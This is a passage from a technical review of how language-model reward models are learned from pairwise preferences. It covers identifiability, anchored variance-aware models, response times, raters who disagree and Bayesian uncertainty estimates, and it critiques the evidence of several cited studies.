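The same eigenvalues appear with the linear kernel, the inner product of the features. Let D be the matrix whose rows are the feature differences for the n comparisons. The difference kernel's matrix is K = DDᵀ, and Σ_P = DᵀD/n, so the nonzero eigenvalues of K are n times those of Σ_P. With a standard Gaussian prior on the weights and comparisons between nearly tied answers, the posterior variance along an eigenvector of Σ_P with eigenvalue s is about 1/(1 + ns/4). After 10,000 comparisons, this variance falls from 1 to 0.04 if s = 0.01, but only to 0.80 if s = 0.0001. If the connectivity is 0.0001, 10,000 comparisons therefore provide very little information about the weights in some direction.

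That direction may not matter for the true reward, so low connectivity is a sign that accuracy may be poor, but not that it will be. In their simulation, Pukdee and colleagues varied how losing answers were chosen. Because they kept the true reward fixed at ln(p₊/p₋), favouring very good or very bad losers concentrated the winners on the same few answers, and connectivity fell from about 4 to as low as 0.006. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

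The margin, or the size of the true utility difference between answers, also matters because even a small error can reverse two answers that are nearly tied. Spacing the rewards evenly without changing their order reduced the number of comparisons the model needed to rank the answers correctly. Choosing losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

### The four datasets

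For the test on real data, Pukdee and colleagues took 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. HH-RLHF contains dialogues with an Anthropic assistant, labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF is mainly about safety, SHP comes from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They trained linear reward models on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested every model on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had labelled.

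| Training data | Accuracy | Connectivity | Average learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% ± 0.3 | 0.00033 | 10.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% ± 0.5 | 0.00009 | 10.5 |
| SHP | 78.4% ± 0.2 | 0.00151 | 8.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% ± 0.1 | 0.00090 | 11.3 |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that connectivity helps explain differences in accuracy that margins alone do not. SHP has the smallest margins, but accuracy is higher on it than on either safety dataset, both of which have much lower connectivity. Accuracy is highest on UltraFeedback, which has lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins.

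Four datasets are too few to establish this, especially since two explanatory quantities can easily be made to fit four results. If connectivity had nothing to do with accuracy, the two orderings would still match at least this well about one time in five. HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy, although the difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. UltraFeedback is also the only dataset whose training pairs come from the same source as the test, which could explain its lead without margins playing a role. The main evidence for connectivity is therefore SHP's advantage over the two safety datasets, and SHP differs from them in many other ways.

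The connectivity values are puzzling. For this experiment, Pukdee and colleagues normalize connectivity by the average squared disagreement on test pairs, so it should be 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution, but the value for UltraFeedback is 0.0009. Some shortfall is expected, because 10,000 pairs are not many for 4,096 features. With Gaussian features, sampling error alone would lower the value to about 0.13, and a small test sample would lower it further. Most of the gap remains unexplained, so the values are at best a relative measure.

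The learned margins also differ from the true utility differences that the theory requires, and Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to measure those in practice. A learned difference of 10 corresponds to a predicted win rate above 99.99%, yet the models are wrong on 18% to 26% of test pairs. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at this scale because its bound contains the curvature constant κ from the restaurant example, which exceeds 22,000 for a utility difference of 10, and divides by a connectivity below 0.002.

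The test labels limit the conclusions further. Accuracy here means agreement with Skywork's model, which may share errors with the Llama features because both build on Llama-3.1-8B. Skywork's model also gives each answer a single score, so its labels always follow a consistent ranking. The test therefore can't measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when human preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry.

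One clear practical advantage of connectivity is that it depends on the features and on which pairs raters will see, but not on their answers. Developers could therefore compare plans for collecting data before paying for any judgments, provided they know what kind of pairs the reward model will later have to rank.

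## Reward models that also learn the noise: scale and the need for anchors

Bradley–Terry fixes the unit of utility by assuming the same amount of noise in every comparison. This is doubtful for language-model answers, because raters may judge a plain factual answer consistently and a joke quite erratically. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore train a reward model that gives each response a mean r and a standard deviation s. The perceived utility of a response is a Gaussian draw with that mean and deviation, so

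P(A beats B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

A reward model that also learns the noise is Thurstone's model with a separate noise level for each item. If A beats B 60% of the time, the difference in their rewards could be small with little noise or large with a lot of noise. The comparisons alone don't show which is right.

### Why the scale is free

If A and B have means 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%. If the means are 2 and 0 and both standard deviations are 2, the probability is Φ(2/√8), which is also 76%.

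Fang and colleagues state the general proposition that, for any constant b and any c > 0, replacing every mean r by cr + b and every deviation s by cs leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. This holds because b cancels from the difference in the numerator, leaving c times its old value. The denominator is also multiplied by c, since √(c²s(A)² + c²s(B)²) = c√(s(A)² + s(B)²), so their ratio stays the same.

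The proposition uses one b and one c for the whole dataset. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt, b and c can differ between prompts, so every prompt has a free scale as well as a free constant.

With few answers per prompt, the win rates leave even more of the means and deviations undetermined. Means of 1 and 0 with deviations of 1.4 and 0.2 also give 76%, because the squared deviations still add up to 2. One pair therefore can't show which answer gets the noisier judgments. In general, m answers have m means and m deviations. Fixing the constant and the scale leaves 2m − 2 unknowns, while the data supply m(m − 1)/2 win rates. Three answers give three win rates for four unknowns, and typical datasets have only two answers per prompt.

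Choices among three items help with part of this problem. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) allows the errors of different items to be correlated, and shows that best-of-three choices can recover the means and covariances, while pairwise choices can't. Even best-of-three choices leave the constant and the scale undetermined, because shifting or stretching all the utilities together doesn't change which one is largest.

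### What two anchors add

An anchor here is a fixed threshold on the utility scale, and an anchor label records whether the perceived utility of a single response reaches it. Two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, sort responses into three levels, such as bad, normal and good, which amounts to a coarse rating.

Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response reaches each threshold, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Under the Gaussian model,

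r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and then r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, the two descriptions of answer A now make different predictions.

| Answer A | Reaches 0 | Reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, deviation 1 | 84% | 50% |
| Mean 2, deviation 2 | 84% | 69% |

A single threshold τ, such as 0, can't separate the scale of the utilities r from the noise s, however many responses people rate, because stretching all utilities away from τ multiplies r − τ and s by the same factor.

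The two formulas don't involve comparisons, so unlimited three-level ratings alone would determine every mean and deviation, in units set by the numbers we assign to the thresholds. If we set the thresholds to 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, every mean and deviation would be ten times as large.

The spacing of the thresholds affects how many ratings we need. Suppose a response has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we collect 1,000 independent ratings of it. The standard error of the estimated deviation is about 3% with thresholds at ±1.5. It rises to 11% at ±0.1, where the two labels nearly always agree, and to 6% at ±3, where almost every rating is "normal".

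### Where the labels came from

Preference datasets rarely include such ratings, so Fang and colleagues generated them automatically. One version used scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, an existing reward model. The others used a weighted average of the scores, from 1 to 10, that DeepSeek-V4-Pro or DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave each response on six qualities, such as factual correctness and clarity. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the resulting scores.

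These labels don't fit the theory well. In the theory, each label is a fresh noisy judgment, so a response with a large deviation would get different labels on different occasions. Skywork's model always gives a response the same score, so q₁ and q₂ are either 0 or 1 and the formulas have no finite solution. A trained network still predicts intermediate probabilities, because it can't predict every label from its features. But its deviations then partly measure how hard Skywork's scores are to predict, rather than how much human judgments vary.

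Fang and colleagues compared the anchored models with an unanchored Gaussian model and two Bradley–Terry models, one trained on the share of votes for each answer and the other on the majority's choice. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, for reward models built on Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In PersonalLLM, ten other reward models serve as the annotators.

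| Size and training data | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
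| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

At least one anchored model scores highest in every row, but the gains are large only on MultiPref, where two of the small models scored below chance. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the best anchored model beat the first Bradley–Terry model by only 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points in these six cases, and the tables give no margins of error.

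The gains can't come from fixing b and c, because two models that differ only in these constants predict the same probability for every pair and so have the same accuracy and calibration. A more likely source is the knowledge in the labels, since Skywork's model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same labels would have tested this, but the baselines did not include one. Copying the labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 8B model trained on MultiPref with DeepSeek-Flash labels scored 83.1%, slightly above DeepSeek-Flash's own 81.7%.

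The anchored models also did better at picking the best of up to 64 answers, as judged by another reward model, UltraRM-13b. Ranking the answers by r minus a multiple of s, which penalises uncertain answers, improved the picks further. This ranking doesn't depend on b and c either.

In reinforcement learning, where scale does matter, language models trained on the unanchored Gaussian reward soon gave worse answers, as scored by UltraRM, while those trained on anchored rewards kept giving good ones. All runs used the same penalty coefficient, so part of this difference may come from the size of the rewards rather than their quality.

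### The cost of anchors and the effect of wrong ones

Anchors require rating individual responses as well as comparing them. A dataset of 40,000 comparisons can require 80,000 ratings. Fang and colleagues found that the 1B models kept most of their advantage with half the labels. Automatic labels are cheap, but they replace human standards with those of the labelling model.

Random mistakes in the labels bias the estimates in a predictable way. Suppose 40% of labels randomly change to one of the other two levels. With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response with mean 1 and deviation 1 would then appear to have mean 0.71 and deviation 1.13, no matter how many ratings we collected. In simulations with error rates up to 40%, the anchored model still recovered the means and deviations better than the unanchored one.

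Systematic mistakes, which these simulations did not include, are more worrying. If the labelling model overrates long answers, more labels only reinforce that bias in the reward model. Skywork's model also learned from preference data, so the overall level of its scores may be arbitrary for each prompt, which would make a single threshold for all prompts unreliable.

### When the link function is unknown

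Suppose the noise is the same for every pair, and we know only that F, the curve that turns utility differences into win probabilities, is increasing. We can then use win rates to rank utility differences. If B beats C 60% of the time and A beats B 70% of the time, the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C. If we set u(C) = 0 and u(B) = 1, any value of u(A) above 2 fits the win rates for some increasing F, even with unlimited data on these three items.

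More items narrow the range. If A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, then B lies halfway between them under any link. With enough items at closely spaced utilities, only the constant and the scale remain free. To see why, suppose two utilities fit the same data with different links. A difference d under the first utility must always correspond to the same difference m(d) under the second, where m is increasing. Differences add along a chain, so

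m(d₁ + d₂) = m(d₁) + m(d₂).

If the comparisons cover a continuous range of differences, the only increasing functions with this property are multiplications by a positive constant.

Kallus's *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this argument to language models, where it leaves one common scale and one constant per prompt undetermined. Neither affects the trained model if developers fix how far that model may move from the reference model and adjust the penalty β to match.

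Kallus compared DPO, which assumes a logistic link, with three methods that don't assume a particular link. In the most extreme simulation, an answer with a reward 0.5 higher won only 51% of the time, while one with a reward 2 higher won 94%. DPO did well when the true link was logistic and did worse the further the true link was from logistic. The best of the new methods, which estimates the link from the data during training, did well throughout. A small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed the same general pattern, but the most stable method there was a variant of DPO that compares pairs with other pairs.

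The argument fails if the noise can differ freely from pair to pair. Xing proves that any reward whose differences have the right sign for every compared pair then fits the data, because we can choose each pair's noise level to match its win rate. A linear utility is an exception if the feature differences point in every direction, because the signs alone then determine the weights up to scale. However, Kallus notes that the classical estimator's error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many comparisons, instead of the usual four.

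### Learning from the direction alone

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) improves a policy without estimating a reward or a link. The algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and has a judge repeatedly compare a batch of outputs from the old policy with a batch from the new one. If the new policy wins most of these comparisons, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction.

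Zhang and Ying prove that this leads to a policy that small changes can barely improve, though it may not be the best one. The method needs many votes, since halving the part of the error bound that comes from limited votes takes 16 times as many at each step.

Judging batches is necessary because the better policy can lose most single comparisons. Suppose one policy always produces an output worth 1, and another produces an output worth 3 40% of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 1.2, but a careful judge prefers the first policy's output 60% of the time. Comparing averages over large batches would reveal the better policy, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not judge such averages accurately.

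### A comparison function with no fixed form

We can also drop the assumption that only the utility difference matters. *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons* (Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell, 2025) gives each player a skill between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, and lets the probability that a player with skill x beats one with skill y be an unknown function b(x, y).

Without restrictions, this function is not identifiable. If π is any rearrangement of the interval that keeps the uniform distribution uniform, and we relabel each skill x as π⁻¹(x), then b*(x, y) = b(π(x), π(y)) gives every match the same probability as b. For example, π(x) = 1 − x gives the best player the lowest skill, and no match result can rule this out.

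Requiring b to increase strictly with the first player's skill removes the ambiguity, because any rearrangement that changed the skills would break their order or their uniform distribution. The skills are then percentiles. A player with a skill of 0.7 is better than 70% of players, and the distance between two skills measures only the share of players between them.

Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell fitted b with smooth increasing polynomials and, separately, with a neural network. Both methods roughly recovered the true function in simulations with 1,024 players and 64 matches each, and they agreed closely on 11 real datasets. In men's tennis, a function fitted only to wins and losses predicted well enough to overcome a bookmaker's profit margin. But good predictions don't require identifiable skills, since b and b* predict equally well.

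### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a model in which evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate equal to the utility difference d, with random noise, until it reaches a or −a. The choices alone follow Bradley–Terry with a difference of 2ad. The table uses the paper's large-sample variances to show what response times add when a = 1.

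| Difference d | Better option wins | Average time | Variance per answer, choices only | Variance per answer, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 101 | 3.0 |

The times remain informative even when one option almost always wins.

Times can also separate the utility difference from the noise. The average evidence at the moment of choice is d multiplied by the average time. It also equals a multiplied by the average choice, if we count choices as 1 and −1. Hence

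d/a = average choice / average time.

The noise level doesn't appear in this equation. If two pairs have the same win rate but people decide twice as fast on one of them, its utility difference is twice as large, even if the pairs differ in noise. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the same ratio-based approach to other models of decision-making. Utilities are now measured in units of a, the amount of evidence people require before choosing, so their common scale is still undetermined. The method assumes that a is the same for every pair and that we can subtract the time people spend reading, which is difficult for long answers.

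Results on real text are less encouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) rank each rater's comparisons by speed and train the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. In simulations, this matched Bradley–Terry's performance using 61% to 83% as much data. It didn't help on MultiPref, which records the response times of 227 crowdworkers, perhaps because those times also cover answering extra questions about each pair.

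Asking raters whether their preference was clear or slight raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking the comparisons by how many of the four raters agreed raised it by 3.0 points. This gain shows that individual votes are worth keeping, but agreement among raters is a rough estimate of the win rate, so it isn't a new source of scale.

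## Raters who disagree: what comparisons hide about a population

In one population, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so if each person makes one anonymous comparison, no number of comparisons can tell the two apart. Bradley–Terry gives all three answers the same utility in both.

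The difference matters to anyone who can offer more than one answer. In the first population, offering A and C gives everyone their favourite. In the second, any two answers leave a third of people without their favourite. Asking other questions reveals the difference immediately.

| What we ask each person | Two camps | All six orders |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50% choose A | 50% choose A |
| Which of the three is your favourite? | nobody chooses B | 33% choose B |
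| A or B, and then B or C? | all who choose A over B also choose B over C | 33% of those who choose A over B also choose B over C |

Favourites and pairwise results together determine how common each order is. People who prefer B to C either have B as their favourite or rank the three options in the order A, B, C. The share with the order A, B, C is therefore the share who prefer B to C minus the share whose favourite is B. This is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 in the first population and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 in the second.

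*Learning Correlated Reward Models* uses this identity to fit a Gaussian model of a population's utilities. The model used people's rankings of four kinds of sushi to predict their choices between two others. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the logit, which extends Bradley–Terry to several options. On jokes and films it did about as well as the logit. But the two models recommended different sushi menus. For a menu of two items, the logit picked two kinds of tuna, while the Gaussian model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which appeals to people who care less for tuna.

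Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, but choices from every pair and every triple give only 14 independent frequencies. Identifying a population's tastes from such choices therefore requires further assumptions.

### One answer from each person

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each person has a linear utility β·ψ, with known features ψ and weights β that vary across people with density f. The share of people who choose option 1 from a set is

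∫ [exp(β·ψ₁) / Σᵢ exp(β·ψᵢ)] f(β) dβ.

Even if infinitely many people each answer one binary comparison, f, the distribution of weights across people, is not identifiable. For example, when half the people have weights β and half have −β, every pair splits 50–50, whatever β is.

If each person instead names a favourite among three options, f is identifiable, by a theorem that Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. The theorem requires that the options' features vary over an open region around zero, that the options a person sees are unrelated to that person's weights, and that the moments of f don't grow too fast. It also assumes linear utility and logistic noise.

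An example with one feature, such as length, shows why a third option helps. Suppose three answers have feature values of −1, 0 and 1. If half the people give the feature a weight of 2 and half give it −2, 12% choose the middle answer. If everyone gives it a weight of 0, 33% do. More generally, the variance of people's weights affects choices between nearly tied options through the curvature of the choice probability p, which is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). This curvature is zero for two tied options, where p = 1/2, but not for three, where p = 1/3.

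The paper's subtitle speaks of "the necessity of ternary preferences", which is too strong as a general claim. For a feature difference d, the binary win rate is

½ + ½ ∫ tanh(β·d/2) f(β) dβ.

Replacing β with −β flips the sign of tanh, so the data depend only on how much more common each taste is than its opposite. If we know that everyone puts a positive weight on accuracy, then no two people have opposite tastes. If the weights are also bounded and the pairs are varied enough, unlimited binary comparisons determine all of f.

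Suppose half the people give accuracy a weight of 1 and half a weight of 3. Under a logistic link, an option that is 1 unit more accurate wins 84% of the time, and one that is 2 units more accurate wins 94%. A single weight that matches the first figure predicts 97% for the second, so the lower rate suggests that people weight accuracy differently. But this inference depends on the logistic link, because identical people with a suitably different link would produce the same win rates.

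Another way around the problem is to ask each person two binary questions and keep their answers linked. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that these linked pairs identify the whole distribution of weights. They assume linear utilities, weight vectors of equal length and the ability to ask about any direction in feature space. If half the people like long, formal answers and half like short, informal ones, separate questions about length and formality each split 50–50. Linking the answers shows that the same people choose long and formal. Asking each person one graded question, whether they *strongly* prefer an option, also identifies the distribution for almost every threshold of "strongly".

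With many varied comparisons per person, we could estimate each person's weights separately. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, which makes separate estimates unrealistic for large reward models.

### Training a model for each hidden group

Their training method, EM-DPO, assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups and trains one language model per group. It uses how well each model predicts a person's choices to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each group. It then retrains every model with DPO, weighting each person's choices by their probability of belonging to that model's group. The experiments repeat these two steps five times.

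Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, each of whom had one of three personalities and made a single choice between phrases describing behaviour. Personalities 1 and 2 have exactly opposite tastes, and each accounts for 30% of users. The table shows how often the resulting models predicted the preferred phrase.

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
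|---|---|---|---|
| Groups known in advance | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The single DPO model learned mainly the third personality, as the theory predicts, because the other two are opposites and cancel out. Three-way choices helped EM-DPO with the opposite personalities, but its accuracy remained far below what is possible when the groups are known. Part of the gain may come from having more data, because choosing a favourite among three options gives two comparisons. The scores also use the trained model that best suits each personality, which favours methods that train several models.

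For developers who can release only one model, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the group models to minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much less utility it gets from the shared model than from its own best model. Both utilities belong to the same group, so the group's free constant cancels. Maximising the utility of the worst-off group would depend on these constants, because adding a constant to one group's utilities can change which group is worst off. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) rules out that objective because it can rank answers differently under utilities that fit the choices equally well.

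On simulated survey respondents from four countries, who each answered 32 questions, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO model. On the personality data, the largest regret was 3.44, compared with 4.14 for the single model. These regrets are for the groups that EM-DPO inferred, so they don't directly show how the original groups would fare.

### Lasting disagreement, noise and forced answers

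A 50–50 vote may also come from people who have no stable preference, or none at all. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate these possibilities for a single question. They score a preference for the first option as 1, a preference for the second as −1, and any other response, such as a tie or a refusal, as 0. They then define

- the average direction μ, which is the mean score
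- the lasting disagreement τ, which is the variance across people of each person's own mean score
- the non-binary share α, which is how often the true response is 0.

When people must pick an option, the model assumes that a response of 0 becomes a fair coin toss. An anonymous forced choice then determines only μ, which is 2p − 1 if a share p choose the first option. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

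α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If 70% choose the first option, α could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.84 − α. For a 50–50 vote, the extremes are as follows.

| Reason for the 50–50 vote | τ | α | Same person repeats their answer | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
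| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice determines τ. It equals twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person's two answers disagree. With a 70–30 vote, different people disagree 42% of the time. If individuals contradict themselves 12% of the time, τ is 0.6. Letting people abstain determines α. We need both kinds of data to determine all three quantities. (A model with learned noise levels doesn't remove this need if its only data are anonymous forced choices.)

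Having each person rank three options once doesn't replace repeating the question. If everyone ranked A, B and C at random, all six orders would be equally common, as in the second population at the start. With the theorem of Fox and colleagues, we can separate random answers from stable tastes only if we assume a form for the noise and observe how choices change with the features.

Each person's repeated answers must be independent given that person's preferences, and memory can easily break this assumption. Suppose people answer at random but, when asked again, half of them remember and repeat their first answer. They would agree with themselves 75% of the time, and the formula would give τ = 0.5 instead of 0. People with no preference must also choose as if by a fair coin flip. If 20% have no preference and always pick the first option, while the rest split evenly, the first option gets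 60% of the vote although the average direction is zero.

Precise estimates of τ also require many answers. Asking 100 people the same question twice gives τ to within about ±0.2 when the vote is close and τ is small. Doing this for 10,000 questions would take two million answers, so Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats for a smaller calibration set. They tested their estimates only on synthetic data built to satisfy the assumptions. They also stress that lasting disagreement may reflect different readings of the instructions rather than different values.

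### What a single fitted utility represents

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a mixed population ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another option. The result assumes a separate utility for each option and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It holds because the best fit matches each option's predicted average win rate to its actual one (apart from slight shrinkage if the fit includes a penalty), and the predicted rate rises with the option's utility. The fitted utility therefore reflects how often raters prefer an option, which can differ from how much the option benefits them on average.

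Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users prefer the other content by 1 unit of utility and 20% prefer the grant information by 6. On average, the grant information is better by 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. But the share of users who choose it is

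0.8·F(−1) + 0.2·F(6) = 41.5%,

so the fitted utility difference is −0.34. A chatbot trained on this utility would show less about grants. If the minority's preference were 60 instead of 6, the share would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because those students already choose the grant information almost every time.

Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about who answered, we can't in general learn which option has the higher average utility. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues show that one comparison per person determines the average weights. The two results are compatible because the second assumes linear utilities and weight vectors of equal length.

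The average utility is also identifiable if utilities are linear and the noise is Bradley–Terry. It can be estimated from comparisons between nearly tied options, because the logistic curve is almost straight there. If a tenth as much grant information changed everyone's utility by a tenth as much, that information would win 50.9% of comparisons, a majority that correctly favours the grant. Detecting so small a lead would take about 11,500 answers, and the conclusion would depend on utility being proportional to the amount of information.

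As with preference cycles, the fitted ranking depends on which options raters see. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the people give three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility. If the first two answers appear equally often, the fitted utility ranks the second answer first only when the third makes up less than 3.7% of the answers shown. Above that share, the first answer ranks first, even with unlimited data.

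Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, using utilities estimated for political groups. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. People within each political group also differ, so even these utilities are pooled.

### Repeated labels from identified raters

A practical response is to record who gave each label and collect several labels from each person. Shirali and colleagues use two labels from the same person to estimate the variance of utility differences across people, then correct DPO for it. In a small simulation with three types, the corrected policy moved closer to the one that maximises average utility. But the correction is an approximation around the average, and it can fail when a group's preference is strong. In the grant example, the corrected equation has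 several solutions, and even the one closest to the true average of 0.4 is −0.55, which is further off than the uncorrected estimate of −0.34.

Under Bradley–Terry, the average utility difference is exactly identifiable if every type of person labels every pair. Among pairs on which all types agree, the log-odds of the shared choice equal the sum of the types' utility differences. If four high-income students and one low-income student represent the chatbot's users, their utility differences sum to 6 − 4 = 2. The five agree only 0.6% of the time, but when they do, the odds favour the grant information by exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, and ln(7.4)/5 recovers the average of 0.4.

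Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard the cases where raters disagree. The alternative is to fit a reward model for each type and average them, which uses all the labels but needs enough data from each type.

Even then, repeated labels measure strong preferences poorly. A student who prefers the grant information by 6 has a 78% chance of choosing it in all 100 of 100 independent comparisons, and that result gives no finite estimate of the preference's strength. Each person's utilities are also measured in units of their own noise, so averaging across people requires an assumption about how those units compare. And if low-income students are missing from the sample, repeating labels from the other raters will not reveal what those students need.

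## Measuring uncertainty in language-model reward models

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, taught a robot arm which mini-golf shots people liked. People watched two shots at a time and chose the one they preferred. The model describes a shot by its speed and angle and gives the reward a Gaussian process prior, so it can represent any order of preference among the eight targets, which a linear reward in speed and angle can't. As in the room-temperature example, the method uses Thurstone's link and Laplace's method, and chooses questions by expected information.

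Bıyık and colleagues remove the free constant by conditioning the prior on a reward of zero at one arbitrary point. They argue that this adds no assumption, because we can shift any reward to satisfy it. But conditioning a prior, unlike shifting a function, can change the variance of reward differences. For the items at 0, 1 and 3, conditioning on f(0) = 0 lowers the prior variance of f(0) − f(3) from 1.98 to 1.00, and that of f(1) − f(3) from 1.73 to 1.37. The covariance of f(x) − f(0), described earlier, also fixes item 0 at zero but leaves every difference unchanged. The way a model handles the free constant can therefore change its margins of error, and the same problem appears in language-model reward models.

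### A Bayesian last layer

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, with no indication of how much data supports it. The simplest way to add a margin of error is to freeze the rest of the network and treat only the last layer's weights, θ, as uncertain. An answer with features z has reward r = θ·z. If each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ, the rewards of two answers with features z and z′ have prior covariance z·z′/λ, so the reward is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel.

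Laplace's method then works as in Chu and Ghahramani's model, but on the weights instead of the utilities. Penalised logistic regression on the feature differences gives the most probable weights θ̂. The curvature there is

H = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢdᵢᵀ,

where dᵢ is the winner's features minus the loser's and pᵢ is the fitted probability of the i-th result. The approximate posterior of θ has covariance H⁻¹, so for a new pair with feature difference d, the utility difference has mean θ̂·d and variance dᵀH⁻¹d.

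Anything the two answers share cancels in d, so it doesn't affect the variance. Working with weights also saves computation. With 4,096 features, H has 17 million entries, while the difference kernel's table for 62,000 comparisons would have 3.8 billion.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses this method to choose comparisons, and calls the result Bayesian RLHF. For each prompt, the algorithm draws rewards for several answers from the posterior and keeps the answer with the highest draw. It then chooses a second answer to compare with the first by mixing two rules, with a setting α controlling the mix. One rule favours answers that are predicted to win often, and the other favours the answer whose win probability against the first has the largest posterior variance.

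They tested it on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using another reward model in place of human raters. After 1,400 comparisons, the new reward model predicted 59.7% of test preferences correctly with an equal mixture of the rules and 56.1% with random pairs, averaged over three runs. The balance between the rules hardly mattered, since accuracy was 59.6% with the variance rule alone and 59.3% without it. In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, the version without the variance rule did best, at 63.5%, while random pairs gave 54.9%. Much of the gain may therefore come from comparing good answers rather than from measuring uncertainty.

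Training in this experiment also changed about 6 million weights in the network's last two layers, but the posterior covered only the final layer's weights, of which there were about 512. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a broader alternative that applies Laplace's method to LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added throughout a network.

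### Four methods on one benchmark

The most common alternative is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and use the standard deviation of their scores to measure uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares two kinds of ensemble with two other methods.

| Method | Where the spread comes from | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of the same features | frozen |
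| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of adapters | each set adapts it |
| Dropout | 20 random masks that switch off some final features of a DPO-trained model | fine-tuned |
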